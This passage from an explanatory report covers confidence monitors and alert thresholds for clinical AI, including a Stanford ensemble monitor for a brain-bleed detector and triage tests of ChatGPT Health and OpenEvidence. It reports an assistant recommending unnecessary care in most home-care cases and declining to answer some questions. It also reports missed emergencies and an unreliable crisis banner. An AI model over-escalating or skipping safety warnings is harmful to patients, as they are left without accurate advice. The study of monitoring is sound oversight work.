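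These percentages wouldn't apply directly to a current commercial model. The five models answered 61% of SLAKE questions correctly on average, while a model that is right 95% of the time would meet a 20% limit with no monitor. Another language model, rather than clinicians, judged whether answers were correct, though it agreed with a human checker on 96.5% of a sample of free-text answers. The need for local labels probably applies more widely than these percentages do.

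An alert threshold can fail when the language changes. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, a threshold that gave Jev 95% accuracy in English achieved that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other language settings. Ordinary typing mistakes also made thresholds set on clean text miss their target accuracy. A hospital that tests an assistant on carefully written questions should therefore also include some written in a hurry on the ward.

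### Separate thresholds by severity and patient group

Under the cost rule, the threshold should differ between questions because L varies. With k = 4 and d = 0.5, the threshold is a 0.2% chance of error if a wrong dose of a blood thinner costs $4,000 on average, and 20% if a wrong answer about how to store a tablet costs $40. Using the 2% threshold for both would send too few blood-thinner doses and too many storage questions to review.

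A single limit on the average error rate can also hide which questions the assistant is answering. Khanmohammadi and colleagues sorted question types into three levels of harm. High-harm questions made up 14.9% of the SLAKE dataset but only 5.3% of the answers accepted when all errors counted equally, so the system met its error limit mostly by answering less serious questions. When they weighted errors 1, 3 and 9 in order of increasing harm, the share of SLAKE questions that the best possible threshold could accept at a 20% error limit fell from 34.6% to 19.9% for one probe.

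On GMAI-MMBench, by contrast, the share rose slightly as the weights increased. The models did better there at diagnosing disease than at judging image quality, so a deployer can't assume that the assistant does worst on the serious questions. The researchers drafted the harm levels with a language model and no clinician validated them, so a hospital would need to set its own.

An alert threshold based on the overall error rate can miss a high error rate in one patient group. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 dosing questions, 40 of them about infants, and makes 6 errors on the infants and 14 on everyone else. The overall error rate is 2%, well below a 5% limit, but the rate for infants is 15%. A separate threshold for infants could catch this, or the hospital could have a person review all infant doses.

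Separate thresholds require more labels because each group has to pass its own test. To promise 95% accuracy for infants, the hospital would need to check at least 58 answers about infants above the threshold and find no errors. If infants account for 4% of questions, a random sample of all answers would have to contain about 1,450 to include that many. The hospital could check fewer answers by sampling only from those about infants, as long as it still chooses them at random.

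The hospital also has to decide what the error allowance covers. If it tests five thresholds for each of four groups and wants a 5% allowance for all of them together, each of the 20 tests gets 0.25%. At a 10% risk limit, a threshold would then pass with at most two errors in 100 answers, instead of three. This makes it impractical for a small hospital to divide answers into very narrow groups.

Groups can also be based on questions instead of patients. Wang and colleagues separated questions by whether the model's samples all agreed from the start, because confidence means different things in the two cases. With the error limit set at 15%, ProbeGuard could then answer 55% of the unanimous questions, with an observed error rate of 9%.

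### What an average means for one patient

Critics often object that these guarantees apply to averages, while a doctor treats one patient at a time. A guarantee of at most 5% errors still allows a wrong dose for a particular patient. Khanmohammadi and colleagues accept this and write that their guarantee "says nothing about any individual answer". In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Jev gave 728 Portuguese answers a probability that rounded to 1.00, and 4 of them were wrong.

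An average error rate can't show that a particular answer is safe, but a hospital can still use it to decide which answers to review. Most medical statistics have the same limitation. A doctor who knows that a drug causes bleeding in 2% of patients can't say whether a particular patient will bleed, but the figure still helps in deciding whether to prescribe the drug.

The objection is stronger when the average covers very different patients. If the hospital knows that a patient has severely impaired kidneys, the error rate for all patients is the wrong number to use. A rate for patients with impaired kidneys is more relevant, but the hospital needs enough checked answers to estimate it.

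A threshold can't make up for information missing from the question. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* proves that the accuracy of the accepted answers can't exceed what the input allows, whichever rule selects them. If the pharmacist forgets to mention kidney function, as in the earlier example, adding it to the question can raise that limit. Where an error could kill a patient, the hospital may reasonably require a person to check every answer, regardless of the confidence signal.

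## What did a confidence monitor for a brain-scan AI catch, and at what cost?

Radiology researchers at Stanford University built the Ensembled Monitoring Model to warn doctors when a commercial AI product that looks for bleeding in the brain may be wrong. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested the monitor on 2,919 CT scans of the head. The product only reports whether a scan shows a bleed, so it is much simpler than a chat assistant. The study is still useful to a hospital or bank that uses an assistant, because the monitor works without access to a closed product's internals and the researchers counted the monitor's false alarms.

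### How the monitor works

The product has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but its maker doesn't disclose its design or training data. The monitor consists of five neural networks with different designs, which the researchers trained to detect bleeds. Each network analyzes the same scan as the product and outputs yes or no. The confidence signal is the share of the five that agree with the product, so it has only six possible values, from 0% to 100%.

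Software then labels the product's finding as increased, similar or decreased confidence. A "decreased" label is the alert, and it suggests that the radiologist (a doctor who interprets scans) should set the finding aside and read the scan in the usual way.

The five models usually agreed with the product on large bleeds and clearly normal brains. They tended to disagree on small bleeds and on things that look like blood on a scan, such as calcium deposits and some tumours.

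### If any disagreement raised an alert

The simplest rule would raise an alert whenever at least one of the five models disagrees with the product. The published counts show how this rule would have performed on the test scans.

| | Product wrong | Product right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one model disagreed | 454 | 848 | 1,302 |
| All five models agreed | 138 | 1,479 | 1,617 |
| Total | 592 | 2,327 | 2,919 |

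The alerts would catch 454 of the 592 errors (77%), and about 35% of alerts would point to real errors. The monitor can't detect the other 138 errors (23%) because all five models made the same mistake as the product, so only a rule that flagged every scan would catch them.

Fang and colleagues describe these shared failures as 4% of cases, and Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* repeats the figure. The 4% is a share of all scans, including the large majority that the product got right. A hospital that wants to know what share of the product's errors the monitor will miss should use the 23% figure.

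Most of the errors were missed bleeds. The product found 783 of the 1,315 bleeds (60%) and wrongly reported a bleed on 60 of the 1,604 scans without one. At least one of the five models disagreed with the product on 415 of the 532 missed bleeds. On the other 117, all five also reported a normal scan.

Bleeds are also much rarer in most hospital departments than in the test set, where 45% of scans had one. At a prevalence (share of scans with a bleed) of 5%, an alert at any disagreement would flag 46% of all scans, and only 8.5% of the alerts would be real. This assumes that the product and monitor perform as well on scans with bleeds, and on scans without them, as they did in the test. Few radiologists would tolerate so many false alerts, so the researchers set stricter thresholds.

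### The stricter thresholds and their results

Fang and colleagues used different alert thresholds for positive findings, where the product reports a bleed, and negative findings, where it reports none. A positive finding gets an alert if no more than two of the five models agree with it. A negative finding gets one only if all five models detect a bleed. Radiologists helped choose these thresholds based on the product's accuracy at each level of agreement. The researchers seem to have used the same scans to set and test the thresholds, which may make the results slightly too favourable.

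The researchers then resampled the scans to imitate departments with a prevalence of 30%, 15% or 5%. They calculated how much the accuracy of the product's findings would rise if a radiologist corrected every error that triggered an alert, and how often an alert would be false.

| Prevalence | Product's finding | Relative gain in accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Bleed | 4.7% | 0.89% |
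| 15% | Bleed | 11% | 0.45% |
| 5% | Bleed | 38% | 0.14% |
| 30% | No bleed | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | No bleed | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | No bleed | 0.41% | 1.4% |

They concluded that the gains outweigh the false alarms at every prevalence for positive findings, but only at 30% prevalence for negative findings.

### Putting gains and false alarms in the same units

The two percentages in each row can't be compared directly, because the gain is relative to the product's accuracy on positive or negative findings alone, while the false-alarm rate appears to be a share of all scans. Converting both to numbers of scans makes the comparison fairer.

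In 10,000 scans with a prevalence of 5%, the product would report a bleed on about 653 at the error rates in the test and be right on 298, an accuracy of 46%. A relative gain of 38% adds 0.38 × 298 = 113 correct findings. A false-alarm rate of 0.14% of all scans means 14 false alarms. The table shows the same calculation for the other rows.

| Prevalence | Product's finding | Product's errors per 10,000 scans | Errors flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
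|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Bleed | 262 | 84 | 89 | 49% |
| 15% | Bleed | 318 | 98 | 45 | 69% |
| 5% | Bleed | 355 | 113 | 14 | 89% |
| 30% | No bleed | 1,214 | 229 | 110 | 68% |
| 15% | No bleed | 607 | 115 | 130 | 47% |
| 5% | No bleed | 202 | 37 | 140 | 21% |

These estimates come from rounded percentages, but they are consistent with each other. The monitor flags about 32% of false reports of a bleed and 19% of missed bleeds at every prevalence, as expected if only the mix of scans changes.

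For positive findings, the researchers' conclusion holds up well at 5% and 15%. At 30%, the monitor raises slightly more false alarms than real ones, so the benefit is less obvious than comparing 4.7% with 0.89% suggests. The 38% gain also comes from few cases, since the test set had only 60 false reports of a bleed and the monitor flagged about 19 of them.

The 38% is a gain on scans where the product reported a bleed. Every error on these scans is a false report, so the gain consists of fewer false reports and no additional bleeds found. Stanford Medicine incorrectly describes it as a gain on images that contain a bleed.

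Among scans the AI read as negative, at 5% prevalence, the monitor would flag 37 missed bleeds and raise 140 false alarms, so about one alert in five would be real. Under the cost rule from the previous section, these alerts could easily be worthwhile, because a missed brain bleed can be fatal and a second look at a scan takes little effort.

The stricter thresholds miss most errors, however. On the original test scans, they would have flagged roughly 120 of the 592 errors, compared with 454 for the rule that flags any disagreement. In return, false alarms would have fallen from 848 to about 65.

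The label for increased confidence can also mislead radiologists. At 5% prevalence, about a third of the positive findings that all five models agree with would still be wrong, compared with the product's usual error rate of 54% on positive findings. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong finding could give doctors false confidence.

### Conflicting accounts of the negative findings

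The paper's 2025 preprint states that the burden of false alarms "did not exceed" the gains for negative findings at 15% and 5% prevalence. Its own figures contradict this at 5%, where the false-alarm rate was 1.4% and the gain was 0.41%. The statement also conflicts with the researchers' conclusion that there was a net benefit only at 30% prevalence.

Stanford Medicine's account of the version published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2025 says the opposite of the preprint: the gains at lower prevalence "were outweighed by the burden of unnecessary reviews". *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), also says that false alarms often outweigh the improvements when prevalence is low, so the preprint's sentence is probably a slip. But the corrected wording still compares percentages in different units, and at 15% prevalence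 the numbers of flagged errors and false alarms are nearly equal.

When the researchers checked 8,935 scans at their own institution, bleeds appeared on 35% of inpatient scans, 9% of outpatient scans and 6.5% of emergency scans. The favourable 30% prevalence setting is therefore closest to the inpatient rate, although Stanford Medicine and Carey's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* both link it to emergency departments.

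*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) also found a low rate in emergency care, with bleeds on 4.5% of 3,902 scans at an emergency hospital in Stockholm. If an emergency department adopted the monitor because of the 30% results, most of its alerts on negative findings could therefore be false. Each hospital should measure its own prevalence before setting the thresholds.

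### What radiologists would add

The gains hold only if radiologists correct every error that gets an alert. The gains are also measured against the accuracy of the product alone, although a radiologist reads every scan. Even without the monitor, radiologists would find many of the bleeds that the product misses, so the benefit to patients is smaller than the gain in the product's accuracy.

In the Stockholm results, the first doctors to read the scans, typically trainees, missed 24 of 176 bleeds (14%), and the specialists who read them again missed 8 (5%). If first readers would also miss 14% of the 37 bleeds that the monitor flags at 5% prevalence, the alerts could help them catch roughly five more bleeds per 10,000 scans. The true number may be higher, because the bleeds a product misses are probably harder to see than average.

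The 140 false alarms would add some reading time. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) measured this for another bleed detector, used by radiologists who read scans remotely. Scans that the detector falsely flagged took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read, compared with 8 minutes 38 seconds for scans where neither the detector nor the radiologist found a bleed. If each false alarm adds a minute, 140 of them take about 2.3 hours, or roughly half an hour for each additional bleed found. The alert may not account for the whole minute, because scans that software misreads may also take people longer to read.

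On these numbers, alerts on negative findings look worthwhile even at 5% prevalence, contrary to the researchers' conclusion. The main argument for their conclusion is that false alarms also erode trust, which the estimate leaves out. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists with access to the detector in that remote-reading service. Only 18.5% agreed that its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 34% thought the time spent on them outweighed the benefits.

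About 21% of that detector's alerts were correct, the same share as for the Stanford monitor's alerts on negative findings at 5% prevalence. But the detector falsely flagged about 8% of scans without a bleed, several times the monitor's rate, so radiologists might tolerate the monitor better. However, the monitor's alerts would add to the product's own false reports.

Evidence is mixed for the assumption that doctors would correct every flagged error. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, trainees missed 12 bleeds, six of which the AI had flagged, while senior radiologists missed none of the bleeds that the AI flagged. The assumption therefore seems safer for senior radiologists than for trainees.

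Radiologists also differ in how they respond to the same software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at a large American health system. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. Even after five years, some rejected about half and others almost none. Some of these rejections were probably correct, so the rates don't measure how often radiologists ignore good advice. But with differences this large, radiologists probably wouldn't all respond to a low-confidence alert in the same way.

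### What the monitor costs to build

The researchers trained the five models on 18,370 labelled scans from a public collection. Volunteer specialists in brain imaging labelled the scans, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2019). Each monitor works for only one task, so a hospital that wanted to monitor a product for lung clots would need a different set of labelled scans and five new models. The licence for the brain-scan collection allows only academic and non-commercial use, so a company couldn't simply sell a monitor trained on it.

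A smaller set of scans may be enough. The preprint reports that the benefit of more data began to level off after about 10,000 scans, while the 2026 brief puts this point at about 4,600, roughly a quarter of the full set. At 5% prevalence, a version with smaller networks trained on 918 scans did best. Fang and colleagues suggest that large models trained on the full set had adapted too closely to its 41% prevalence. They recommend starting with four or five models, since performance generally improved as they added more.

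Some hospitals might get worse results than Stanford did. *Automated Computer-Aided Detection and Classification of Intracranial Hemorrhage* lists Stanford as one of three institutions that supplied scans for the public collection. The separate test scans also came from Stanford, so the patients and scanners may have resembled those in the training data more than another hospital's would.

The monitor's performance also differed by gender, age and racial group. The 2026 brief suggests this could be because some groups were underrepresented in the training data, or because the training and test patients differed. It gives no figures for these differences, so a hospital would have to measure them on its own patients to know whether, for example, the monitor misses more errors in older women.

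Replacing a weak product could prevent more missed bleeds than monitoring it, so a hospital should check whether a better one is available before paying for a monitor. If radiologists corrected every flagged error, monitoring the Stanford product with the stricter thresholds would raise the share of bleeds found from 60% to about 67%. Of the three commercial products that Järlevi and colleagues tested in Stockholm, two found 61% and 64% of bleeds, but the third found 90% and also raised the fewest false alarms. The scans were different, so this is only a rough comparison.

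### The policy proposals

In their May 2026 brief, Fang and colleagues argue that hospitals can't be left to monitor AI products on their own. They propose that policymakers consider requiring vendors to enable performance monitoring as a condition of deployment. A vendor with several products would designate at least one core system to enforce safety and accountability standards across all of them. Because vendors are often reluctant to reveal how their models work, they suggest that an independent body may need to oversee the monitoring. For radiology, they propose the American College of Radiology, which could make real-time monitoring part of its accreditation of imaging facilities.

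The study gives good support to the claim that an outside group can monitor a closed product without the vendor's help, but weaker support to a requirement for alerts when a doctor reads a scan. The brief states that the monitor can reduce radiologists' mental workload, but the study calculated what would happen if radiologists corrected flagged cases and didn't measure their workload or their diagnoses. A trial in which radiologists read scans with and without the alerts would be a better basis for a national requirement.

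At its 2026 annual meeting, the American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, a set of recommended steps for facilities. It also plans a formal accreditation programme for AI, which is expected to win approval in spring 2027, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *American College of Radiology to establish AI accreditation program*.

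## What should happen when confidence is low?

The notice beside the enoxaparin dose is one way to respond to a low-confidence signal. The table lists eight responses, roughly from least to most intrusive, with typical costs for a short answer about a dose.

| Response | Who bears the cost | Added delay | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | Patients who get the wrong answers; staff who read the log | None | The error does harm before anyone reads the log |
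| Mark the doubtful sentence | The reader | Seconds to a minute per mark | There are so many marks that the reader skips them |
| State the doubt in words | The reader | A few seconds | The wording is vague, or the reader has no way to check |
| Ask for the missing fact | The user | One more exchange | The user doesn't know the answer, or nothing was missing |
| Check with another model | The deployer, which pays for the extra calls | Seconds, or minutes with a search | Both models make the same mistake |
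| Abstain | The user, who has to look elsewhere | As long as the other source takes | The user turns to a worse source |
| Hold the answer for a person | The reviewer and the waiting patient | Minutes to days | The queue outgrows the staff, or reviewers approve without checking |
| Fall back to fixed rules | Staff who maintain the rules; patients the rules don't fit | Almost none | The case is unusual or the rules are out of date |

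A false alarm wastes more time when the response is more intrusive. The monitor in the earlier example raises 135 alerts a day, 95 of them on correct answers. If a pharmacist spends one minute on each notice, the alerts take a little over two hours a day. If a senior pharmacist has to approve every flagged answer and spends five minutes on each, they take more than 11 hours, and 95 correct doses are delayed.

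The cost rule for setting a threshold can also help a hospital choose between responses. Suppose a notice costs $1 of a pharmacist's time and gets one error in five corrected, while holding the answer costs $20 and gets nine in ten corrected. An uncaught wrong dose costs $400, as before. If an answer has probability p of being wrong, the notice saves 80p − 1 dollars on average, and holding the answer saves 360p − 20. The hospital would then need two thresholds, one at 1.25% for showing the notice and one at about 6.8% for holding the answer instead. Clinics in Kenya used a similar graded design, with green, yellow and red alerts.

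### Who receives the alert

A low-confidence notice to a lay user should include something the person can do, such as calling the pharmacy before the next dose of a medicine. A pharmacist who learns that a dosing interval is doubtful can check the dosing guide, but a patient at home usually can't. The patient might skip a dose of a blood thinner out of fear, or might conclude that every answer without a notice is safe.

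Even good advice often fails to change a lay person's mind. In a randomised trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* measured how well people judged the urgency of medical cases before and after using a tool. With the symptom checker Ada, their accuracy rose from 53% to 65%. With ChatGPT, it stayed at about 54%. When participants first judged a case wrongly and Ada gave them the right advice, they switched to the right decision only 37% of the time. A warning that an answer may be wrong, without a better answer, would probably correct even fewer errors.

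A back-office reviewer has more time than a pharmacist on the ward and can notice patterns, for example that most of the week's alerts concern infants. But the reviewer can't see the patient and may reach the case hours later. Back-office review can work for a discharge letter that goes out tomorrow, but not for a dose that a nurse will give in ten minutes.

### Marking sentences in a medical summary

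Confidence signals don't detect what an answer leaves out, which is a serious gap when a model summarises a patient's record. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a system that flags sentences without changing the draft summary. Red flags mark summary sentences that the record doesn't support, and blue flags mark sentences in the record that seem important but are missing from the summary.

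To assign blue flags, the software has a small model (GPT-5-mini) rate each sentence in the record five times for importance and five times for how well the summary covers it. The software converts the ratings to 1, 0.5 or 0 and averages each set. Suppose the record states that a doctor stopped the patient's blood thinner. Four ratings of "essential" and one of "relevant" give an importance score of 0.9. Three ratings of "omitted" and two of "partial" give a coverage score of 0.2, so the omission score is 0.8 (1 minus 0.2). If the thresholds are 0.6 for importance and 0.5 for omission, the sentence gets a blue flag.

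The deployer has to set the importance and coverage thresholds together. Bedi and colleagues did so with Learn-then-Test, limiting the average share of a document's omissions that get no flag to 15%. When they set only the importance threshold this way and then added an untested coverage threshold, the average share rose to between 19% and 50%, depending on the dataset.

The researchers tested the system on five sets of medical texts, using labels from GPT-5 as the standard. The red flags fell on 8% to 24% of summary sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones. The published rates imply that about a fifth to a half of the red flags were correct. Abstention would have been much more wasteful, because the system would have had to reject 28% to 84% of whole summaries to meet the same limit on missed errors.

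The blue flags caught about 90% of the omissions, but on long records they left the doctor with a lot to read. They marked 26% of the sentences in radiology findings and 29% in transcripts of consultations, compared with 62% to 72% in three sets of longer documents. In one hospital's discharge records, they marked an average of 236 out of about 359 sentences per record.

Part of the problem seems to be what counted as an omission. GPT-5 had labelled 61% of the sentences in those discharge records as important content missing from the summary, but the summaries had only a tenth as many sentences as the records, so they could not have included it all. Clinicians also disagree about what matters. On the consultation transcripts, the system failed to flag 7% of omissions according to one clinician's labels and 21% according to another's.

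In a small study, three clinicians completed 75 reviews of summaries, about half of them with the flags. They highlighted important content missing from the summary and then edited the summary.

| Share of important omissions | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by the clinician or flagged by the system | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

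The paper's main result from this study, the rise from 50.4% to 79.0%, counts a flagged omission as a success even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own highlights rose by only 10 points, which could be due to chance. When the researchers used software to relabel the edited summaries, they found that omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without the flags. Clinicians also edited unsupported sentences at similar rates whether or not the sentences had a red flag. The study therefore supports the claim that flags can show doctors more omissions without adding time, but it gives little reason to think the final summaries were better.

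### Asking the user before raising an alert

Asking a question can be better than issuing a warning when the user has information the software lacks. *Project Hermes* (Chakraborty, 2026) applies this idea to wearable devices that predict health problems. When a device detects a possible migraine, a language model asks the wearer about symptoms and recent activity, and the software updates the probability that the signal is real. It raises an alert if the probability becomes high, stays silent if it becomes low, and asks another question otherwise.

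The update uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common an answer is before a real migraine than at a false alarm. In the pilot, 18 of the 47 signals from the device's predictor were real and 29 were false, so the starting odds of a migraine are 18/29 = 0.62. Suppose the wearer reports a stiff neck, and this answer is three times as common before a migraine as at a false alarm. Multiplying the odds by three gives 1.86, or a probability of 65%. If the wearer instead reports having just exercised, and this answer is only a fifth as common before a migraine, the odds fall to 0.12, or a probability of 11%.

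Hermes reduced false alarms from 29 to 2, using an average of 3.2 questions per signal, while the share of migraines detected fell only from 92% to 89%. This took about 150 questions over 60 days, or five to six for each false alarm avoided. The false-positive rate fell from 61.7% to 12.5%, a reduction of about 80%, though the paper reports it as 34%.

The pilot had only one participant, who both answered the questions and recorded the migraines, so it shows little more than that the method can work. The same idea applies to the earlier case where the pharmacist forgot to mention the patient's kidneys, but not to the case where the model has learned the wrong dosing rule.

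### A second check from another system

A hospital can use a second model to filter alerts before anyone sees them. If it sends the 135 flagged answers to a model that clears 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, the pharmacists get 51 alerts, 32 of which are real errors. The positive predictive value rises from 30% to 63%, but the second model dismisses 8 real errors, so missed errors rise from 10 to 18. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much more carefully the pharmacists check 51 alerts than 135.

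Several companies now sell tools that check AI assistants' answers for clinicians. MDCalc, which publishes online medical calculators, launched one called CrossCover in November 2026. According to *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI* (Yesil, 2026), CrossCover removes details that identify the patient from each question before it reaches the AI assistant, and a feature called CrossCheck then compares the assistant's answer with established medical evidence.

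CrossCheck uses outside evidence, so it could catch an error that the assistant repeats in every sample. Yesil notes that it adds a step to the clinician's work and depends on the quality of the databases it searches, and that accuracy checks don't guarantee better outcomes for patients. Removing identifying details could also cause errors if the filter took out a fact that affects the dose, such as the patient's age. In *The Trust Layer*, an essay on MDCalc's blog, Walker argues that clinical AI won't spread widely until there is proof that it can be trusted. MDCalc has a commercial interest in this view, and published trials would be better evidence for CrossCover than Walker's argument.

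Doximity, a clinical AI company, has a tool that verifies doses. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the tool outperformed general-purpose models. Doximity released that research itself, so a hospital should test a tool like this on the hospital's own questions before relying on it.

OpenEvidence, an assistant for doctors that searches the medical literature, uses a less intrusive design. Its EvidenceGrade feature rates the quality of the literature using GRADE, a standard framework, and displays the rating (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). A doctor can see from the rating how strong the research is, but not how likely the answer is to be right. For example, excellent trials support the usual dose of enoxaparin, but an answer that cites them can still be wrong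 for a patient with impaired kidneys.

### Handing over a case with reasons

When software passes a case to a person, it can also pass on the arguments for and against each answer. Strong, Men and Noble (2025) call this guided deferral in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*. Their system reads reports of spine scans and decides whether each describes a particular disorder. A language model states the probability that the disorder is present, and a small classifier estimates the same probability from the model's activations. The system can use either number or their average.

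The system then measures how far the probability p is from even odds:

certainty = 2 × |p − 0.5|

A probability of 0.60 gives a certainty of 0.2, and a probability of 0.95 gives 0.9. With a certainty threshold of 0.5, a person would decide the first case and the model would decide the second.

This formula gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 the same certainty, 0.6, so it treats a possible missed disorder and a possible false diagnosis as equally urgent. If missing a compressed nerve is much worse than wrongly suspecting one, a hospital should send more of the reports near 0.2 to a person.

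In one example from Strong and colleagues, a medical report describes a narrowed opening in the lower spine that is pressing on a nerve. The guidance lists this as the top reason to diagnose foraminal stenosis, the medical name for such narrowing. The top reason against the diagnosis is that the report never names the condition. The guidance puts the probability of the diagnosis at 60%. A reviewer can check both reasons against the report in a few seconds, but would have nothing to check if given only the probability.

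The researchers tried the guidance on 20 people with biomedical backgrounds but no special knowledge of spinal disorders. Each person judged the 30 reports the model was least certain about, roughly 5% of the test set. They answered first and received the guidance only if they disagreed with the model. They could then change their answer or keep it.

Asking for the person's own judgment first is a sensible way to limit automation bias. But with this design, the guidance can't correct a mistake that the person and the model both make, because the person never receives the guidance in that case. Strong and colleagues conclude from the pilot that the system is effective in practice, but radiologists and spinal surgeons might respond differently because they have more knowledge to help them reject a bad argument.

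### The ChatGPT Health test

Any of these responses can fail if the software triggers it in the wrong cases. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found this problem in OpenAI's consumer health assistant. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms only and one with added findings such as laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and remarks such as a friend's reassurance that the problem wasn't serious, which produced 960 interactions. For each scenario, three doctors decided how urgently the patient needed care.

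ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to the emergency department, in 33 of 64 responses (52%) about emergencies with one clearly correct answer. It recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses (65%) about patients who could have stayed at home, although it never recommended the emergency department for them.

The 52% figure is weak evidence about emergencies in general, because all 64 responses concerned just two conditions. A severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and a dangerous complication of diabetes for the other five. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. The 64 responses are good evidence of a specific weakness with conditions that are getting worse but don't yet look dramatic.

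In the asthma case, the assistant noted in its explanation that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but then played this down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A separate monitor that searched the explanation for such warning signs could have raised an alert even though the final recommendation did not convey urgency.

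ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a link to a suicide and crisis helpline, but this was also unreliable. The researchers tested seven scenarios in which a patient described suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, with 16 variations of each version. The banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 versions. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger.

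Ramaswamy and colleagues call the pattern inverted because the banner appeared less reliably when the danger was greater. It appeared for one of the six versions in which the patient had thought of a method, and for three of the other eight. This difference could easily be due to chance, since if four banners were placed at random among the 14 versions, those six would get one or none about 41% of the time. The effect of the laboratory results is much stronger evidence that the trigger was responding to the wrong things.

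Other assistants also have gaps in their crisis responses. *Large language models for late-life depression* rated the crisis response as complete in 12 of 30 cases for ChatGPT, 8 for Gemini and 4 for Doubao, a Chinese assistant. These ratings concern the text of the answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the banner results.

OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect how people normally use the product. In Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), a spokesperson said ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and only a limited number of users had access to it. OpenAI also told Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, that it continuously updates the model.

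The point about follow-up questions is fair, because the researchers required the assistant to choose among four levels of urgency after a single message, so it couldn't ask for missing facts. But missing facts don't seem to explain the errors on emergencies. ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 47% of emergencies when it had only the symptoms and 56% when it also had the findings, a difference that could be due to chance. The lack of follow-up questions also doesn't excuse a crisis banner that disappears when someone mentions a normal blood test.

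The error rates are probably out of date. The researchers ran the test in January 2026, when ChatGPT Health used a version of GPT-5-mini, and much stronger models have come out since. Frequent updates are a good reason to repeat the test regularly.

### The same test on OpenEvidence

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test of triage*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence the same 960 prompts.

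| Result | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies rated as less urgent | 51.6% | 12.5% |
| Home-care cases rated as more urgent | 64.8% | 68.0% |

OpenEvidence missed far fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health but recommended unnecessary care about as often. Suppose 1,000 people ask for advice, of whom 600 could stay at home and 10 need the emergency department. At the rates in the tests, each assistant would advise about 400 people to get care they don't need. ChatGPT Health would underrate about five of the ten emergencies, and OpenEvidence about one. These figures are rough because the rates come from few scenarios.

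OpenEvidence underrated 25% of emergencies when the prompt gave only symptoms, and none when the prompt also included findings. Asking for vital signs or laboratory results before answering would therefore probably help OpenEvidence, but nothing in the ChatGPT Health results suggests that it would help ChatGPT Health. Asking is also more practical for OpenEvidence, because a doctor can order a blood test and a patient at home usually can't.

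OpenEvidence declined to give an urgency level in 65 of the 960 responses (6.8%). It did so only when the prompt contained symptoms alone and the right answer was home care or a routine appointment. These refusals were fairly harmless, but they prevented none of the missed emergencies. A deployer evaluating abstention should check how often the assistant abstains and whether it abstains on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

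### Falling back to fixed rules

For a narrow task, software can replace a doubtful answer with a rule that people wrote in advance. If the confidence signal for an enoxaparin dose is low, the assistant could show the hospital's dosing table for the patient's weight and kidney function. The table always gives the same dose for the same inputs, and a pharmacist can check every entry before anyone uses it.

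Falling back on fixed rules isn't always safer, though. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British urgent-care service, which follows fixed rules. Both chatbots sent all five emergencies to the emergency department. The symptom checker sent four and recommended a call with a nurse for the fifth, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness. The symptom checker classified all the less urgent cases correctly, while both chatbots rated a kidney infection as more urgent than it was. Five emergencies are too few to decide which system is safer, but they show that a fallback can miss a case that the assistant would have got right.

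The case for a fixed rule is much stronger for a crisis banner. An unnecessary banner takes a few seconds to read, while a missing one could contribute to a death, so the banner is worth showing even when the risk appears low. Software could show it whenever a message contains a phrase from a list of expressions of suicidal thoughts, regardless of any laboratory results. The list would miss indirect wording, such as a wish not to wake up, so the model should be able to add a banner that the rule missed, but not remove one that the rule requires.

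## How do people respond when many alerts are false?

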